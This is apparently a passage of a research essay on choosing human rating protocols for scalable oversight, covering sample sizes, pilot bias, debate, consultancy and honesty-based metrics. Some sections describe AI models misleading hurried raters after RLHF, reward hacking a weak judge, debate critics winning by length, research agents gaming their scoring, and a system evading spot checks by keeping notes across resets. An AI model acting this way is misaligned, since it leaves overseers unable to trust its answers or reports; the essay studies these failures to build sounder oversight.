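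From the third step on, every protocol should use the same average time per label, including the time raters spend reading any help. *Confirmation bias* also recommends comparing the protocols with open consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for whichever answer it chooses, and varying the time on questions where the rater's first belief is wrong. More time might help raters correct themselves, or it might only help them find reasons for their mistake.

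If the choices seem independent, the designer can vary several at once. Four choices with two options each make 16 protocols. With 100 judgements per protocol, each option appears in 800 judgements, so the designer can compare 800 judgements with 800 and estimate a choice's average effect much more precisely than by comparing 100 with 100. The average can mislead when one choice changes the effect of another, as the time limit changes the effect of marked passages.

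### How many judgements a comparison needs

Suppose the current protocol has accuracy p₁ and a new one has p₂. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm when they are equal, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real. The number of judgements needed for each protocol is then about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

At three minutes per judgement, this gives:

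| Accuracies to tell apart | Judgements per protocol | Rater hours per protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 85% | 120 | 6 |
| 70% and 80% | 290 | 15 |
| 70% and 75% | 1,250 | 62 |
| 70% and 72% | 8,100 | 400 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times the work. Full tests of twenty protocols at the 75% level would take 1,250 hours, so a project has to use smaller pilots to choose which protocols to test in full.

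The formula assumes independent judgements. If each rater makes 25 judgements, and results from the same rater have a correlation of 0.02 because some raters are better than others, the 1,250 rises to about 1,850. Having every rater use both protocols on different questions removes most of this problem. Using the same questions for both protocols, with different raters, also helps. If a question that is hard under one protocol tends to be hard under the other, with a correlation of 0.3, about 870 judgements per protocol are enough. The comparison also needs many questions, because a thousand judgements of the same ten questions measure performance on those ten precisely but give little information about performance on others.

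### Why the best pilot disappoints

If twenty protocols are all exactly 70% accurate and each is piloted on 100 judgements, luck will typically move each result by about 4.6 points. The highest-scoring protocol will score about 79% on average, though it is no better than the rest. Running a separate significance test for each protocol doesn't remove the problem. With twenty independent comparisons and no real differences, there is about a 40% chance that at least one protocol will look significantly better than the current one.

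When the protocols really do differ, the winner is usually better than average, but by less than the pilot suggests. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of s points and luck adds an error of e points, the best estimate of a protocol's true lead over the average is

observed lead × s² / (s² + e²).

With s = 3 and e = 4.6, the top-scoring of twenty protocols will score about 80% in the pilot, ten points above the average, but its true accuracy will be about 73%. A designer who adopts it will therefore gain about three points of accuracy rather than the ten measured in the pilot.

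Retesting the top five with 500 judgements each corrects the estimate, often changes the winner, and raises the expected true accuracy of the final choice to a little over 74%. The pilots take 100 rater hours, the retests 125 and the last comparison another 125, for a total of 350. The last comparison has roughly a 70% chance of confirming a gain of that size, so an unclear result would not prove that the new protocol failed.

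Raising accuracy from 70% to just over 74% increases the information in each label by about half. A project that would have needed 8,300 hours of labelling could get the same number of bits in about 5,500, saving about eight times the hours spent on the search. The search breaks even for a project of about 1,000 hours. But these results depend heavily on the true spread among protocols, s, which nobody knows. If s is one point instead of three, the search gains less than a point of accuracy and breaks even only for a project of nearly 5,000 hours. The first round of pilots gives a rough estimate of s, and if the results vary no more than chance would predict, that is a reason to stop. These figures also leave out the cost of paying researchers to build twenty interfaces, which may be more than the cost of the raters.

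### What model judges can replace

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gives reason for caution about running the whole search without people, even though a language model can judge thousands of answers overnight. The study collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models, on claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each judge chose between two statements, read arguments written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

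A search that relied on model judges could have rejected the protocol that worked best for people. Voting weighted by confidence raised people's accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result of any protocol with human judges, but no group protocol significantly improved the models' accuracy. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% and GPT-5.2's from 85% to 90%, but seems to have lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%.

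Part of the difference may arise because the models already knew most of the answers, while the researchers had designed the study so that about half the people would begin with a false belief. The human samples were also small, with about 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy, judging by the percentages. The nine-point gap between debate's final accuracy and consultancy's 48.8% could therefore be due to chance. Still, there is no good reason to assume that protocols rank in the same order for people and for models.

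Model judges are useful for finding protocols that are plainly broken, such as one where the critic wins every time. They can also show what happens over a long training run, which would need far too many judgements from people. They can't measure how long a person takes, whether the person gets tired, or how much practice helps. Before using a model to drop protocols, a designer should run five or six with both human and model judges and compare the rankings. Agreement on the winner alone is weak evidence with so few protocols, because the model has about a one-in-five chance of picking it by luck.

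AI agents can also search for better protocols. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents propose and test ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* explains that the weak model stood in for human supervisors. According to OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), the agents recovered 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do, far more than human researchers did. They also found ways to game the scoring. Agents searching for rating protocols could be just as productive but would have the same incentive to game the scoring, so they should not have access to the questions and raters used in the final test.

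### When a model trains against the protocol

The main objection is that the search tests protocols on fixed answers. Training a model with the winning protocol will change its answers to satisfy that protocol. The protocol that best catches mistakes before training may therefore be poor at catching those that remain afterwards. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes this point about AI-generated research, where the mistakes that remain after optimisation tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch.

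An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Half of a model's errors are factual slips and half are misleading arguments. Raters using protocol A catch 80% of the slips and 20% of the misleading arguments, while raters using protocol B catch 45% of each. In a pilot, A looks better because its raters catch 50% of all errors, compared with 45% under B. Suppose each round of training removes the errors that raters catch and leaves the rest. After one round, four fifths of the errors left under A are misleading arguments, and raters catch only 32% of what remains. After two rounds, they catch 24%. Raters using B still catch 45%, and fewer errors remain in total under B than under A.

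Wen and colleagues reported something like this with real raters, who had three to ten minutes per item and made more mistakes after the model had trained on human feedback or an imitation of it:

| Task and training signal | Rater errors before training | Rater errors after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, reward model for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% |
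| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Later work has weakened this evidence. Chandna and colleagues found that the reward models for the reading questions were not given the stories, so they could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it. The software also cut the stories so short that in about 87% of cases the model being trained could not have worked out the answer. When they fixed these problems and used a newer model, training with the general reward model raised the share of correct answers from 49% to 72%, and the sign of gaming disappeared. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, yet the model still didn't game the reward. The original result therefore seems fragile as well as dependent on the missing text.

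They repeated only one of the three settings and did not repeat the part with human raters. The original team defends the set-up as realistic in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They write that training software commonly cuts long texts and that a rater with little time can't check a long article either. The second point has some force, but a hurried rater can at least look up one passage, which this reward model could not do.

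The objection still holds, because Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead. It is not yet known how large the effect is under ordinary training. Their results also give designers a reason to check early whether both the raters and the reward model can detect what makes an answer right. If either can't, training can improve little except how convincing the answer sounds.

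### Testing after training

The most direct reply is to train a model on each of the last few protocols and test again. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did this with a weaker, fixed model as the judge. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, and the judge decided whether each solution was right. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, it also saw a critique from a second copy of the model in training, and that copy received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

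The baseline model soon learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its solutions got worse. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% for the baseline, and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The larger benefit was that accuracy held up as training went on, which a comparison of peaks would have missed. On tasks without known answers, nobody can tell when to stop training, so a protocol that stays reliable is more useful than one with a slightly higher peak.

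Training also revealed a fault in the debate protocol. At first the critiques had no word limit. They grew longer, and the critic won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but sometimes left the critic too little room to explain its points. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training without such restrictions probably leads to fooling the judge by default. When they weakened the judge further, the model fooled it sooner, but an extra round of debate made up for that.

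People can't supply judgements for a whole training run. A project can instead collect labels under two finalist protocols, train a reward model on each set, and train a small model against each reward model. Fresh raters then judge answers from before and after training, using the same protocol and the same time per judgement. To detect a rise in the error rate from 30% to 40%, each of the four groups needs about 350 judgements, or 70 rater hours in all. In a simpler test, the project doesn't train the small model. It generates many answers to each question, keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, and checks how often raters wrongly accept it. This selects for high scores much less strongly than real training does, so a protocol that passes may still fail the full test.

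### Measuring the advantage of honesty

Another reply is to change what the search measures. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong target when the purpose is to train honest systems. Their counterexample is a protocol in which the judge believes whatever the AI says. When they let a version of Claude choose which answer to defend on school mathematics problems, it chose the right one over 90% of the time, so the judge would be over 90% accurate without any oversight.

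They propose the agent score difference, which compares what an AI system earns by arguing for the truth with what it earns by arguing for a falsehood:

ASD = ln(p_true) − ln(p_false).

Here p_true is the probability the judge gives to the right answer after the AI argues for it, and p_false is the probability the judge gives to the wrong answer after the AI argues for that one. The two needn't add up to 100%, because they come from separate trials. For the judge who believes everything, both are 100% and the difference is zero, so the AI gains nothing extra by being honest.

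Two invented protocols show how the measures can disagree:

| | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's belief in an honest AI | 90% | 75% |
| Judge's belief in a dishonest AI | 70% | 35% |
| Agent score difference | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Average belief in the right answer, AI honest 95% of the time | 87% | 75% |
| Average belief in the right answer, AI honest half the time | 60% | 70% |

With a mostly honest model, A gives better labels today, but B gives the model a much stronger incentive to stay honest, and its labels lose less accuracy if the model doesn't. *Confirmation bias* recommends comparing every protocol with open consultancy. An adviser who is usually right sets a demanding standard for accuracy, but the comparison depends on how honest current models are. A search for a training protocol should therefore record both measures.

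In the benchmark's first experiment, debate gave honesty the largest advantage. Consultancy, where the judge could question the adviser, did worse than letting the judge decide alone, apparently because the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. Yet Irving told AXRP that a judge obviously needs to ask questions, and the expert debates of 2019 support him. Perhaps the judge's questions help when an opponent can correct the answers and hurt otherwise. A trial with people could settle this, but the experiment can't because it used 100 test questions and one small model as the judge.

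To find p_false, the measure requires telling a model to argue for a falsehood. Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if models imitate dishonesty reasonably well. A model that had learned to deceive through training might deceive far better than one told to do so.

### Letting theory narrow the search

Trial and error can't test all 1,296 protocols, and it works only on questions with known answers. UK AISI warns that tasks people can easily check may be unusually favourable to oversight methods and so hide their failures. Theory can help identify which properties a protocol needs and which assumptions about people it relies on.

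In 2025 Hilton and Irving worked through one such assumption in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. They suppose that people are systematically wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, ε, and that nobody knows which ones. In their protocol, one AI, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and another, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may overwrite the human answers to any questions he chooses, up to a fraction ε of all questions. In theory, with ideal players, Alice can win only if her argument holds up under every such set of changes. An argument that depends on a single human answer will usually fail, while one with several independent lines of support may succeed.

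The phrase "all questions" is a problem because people may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters can steer towards strange questions where people are wrong far more often. Those questions could all be among the 1%. A commenter on the post raised the opposite problem. The questions that bear on any one claim are a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so Bob could overwrite them all and block true claims as well as false ones.

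Another commenter asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. One reply was to give a sample of the questions to teams with more expertise and time. If such a team rechecks 300 questions and finds no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1%, provided the team doesn't share the raters' bias. A second reply was to raise ε until the protocol stops being useful and then lower it a little, which is practical but gives no assurance of safety.

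*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such robustness can reduce checking. It considers a long computation that uses many answers from a person or some other source, and whose result would stay the same if a fraction ε of those answers changed. An AI system claims a result and commits to a list of the answers behind it. If the result is false, more than a fraction ε of the listed answers must be wrong, so checking a random sample will probably expose it. About 300 checks are enough to find a wrong answer 95% of the time when ε is 1%, and about 30 when ε is 10%. These numbers don't grow with the length of the computation. In one experiment, the checker consulted its source about 76 times, while a direct calculation would have needed up to 67 million consultations.

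The source in that experiment was a program that recognises handwritten digits, not a person. The method also requires the checker to return the AI system to an earlier state between questions, so that the system can't adjust its answers to earlier questions. It fails if the system can store notes that survive the reset. But unlike debate, it doesn't require one of two AI systems to be honest.

At three minutes each, 300 checks take 15 hours, which is far too long for an ordinary label but reasonable for deciding whether to trust a system. Thirty checks take an hour and a half. Both figures assume that a majority vote of raters is rarely wrong, which would not hold for most protocols in use. Raters on hard questions are often wrong 20% to 40% of the time, and although voting removes random errors, systematic errors can easily exceed 10%. A designer can therefore rule out many protocols before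 a full trial by testing only the last question the rater has to answer. Several raters with plenty of time should answer a sample of these questions, taken from what trained debaters or critics produce. If the majority is wrong on more than a few per cent, the protocol needs to break the problem down further before it reaches a person.
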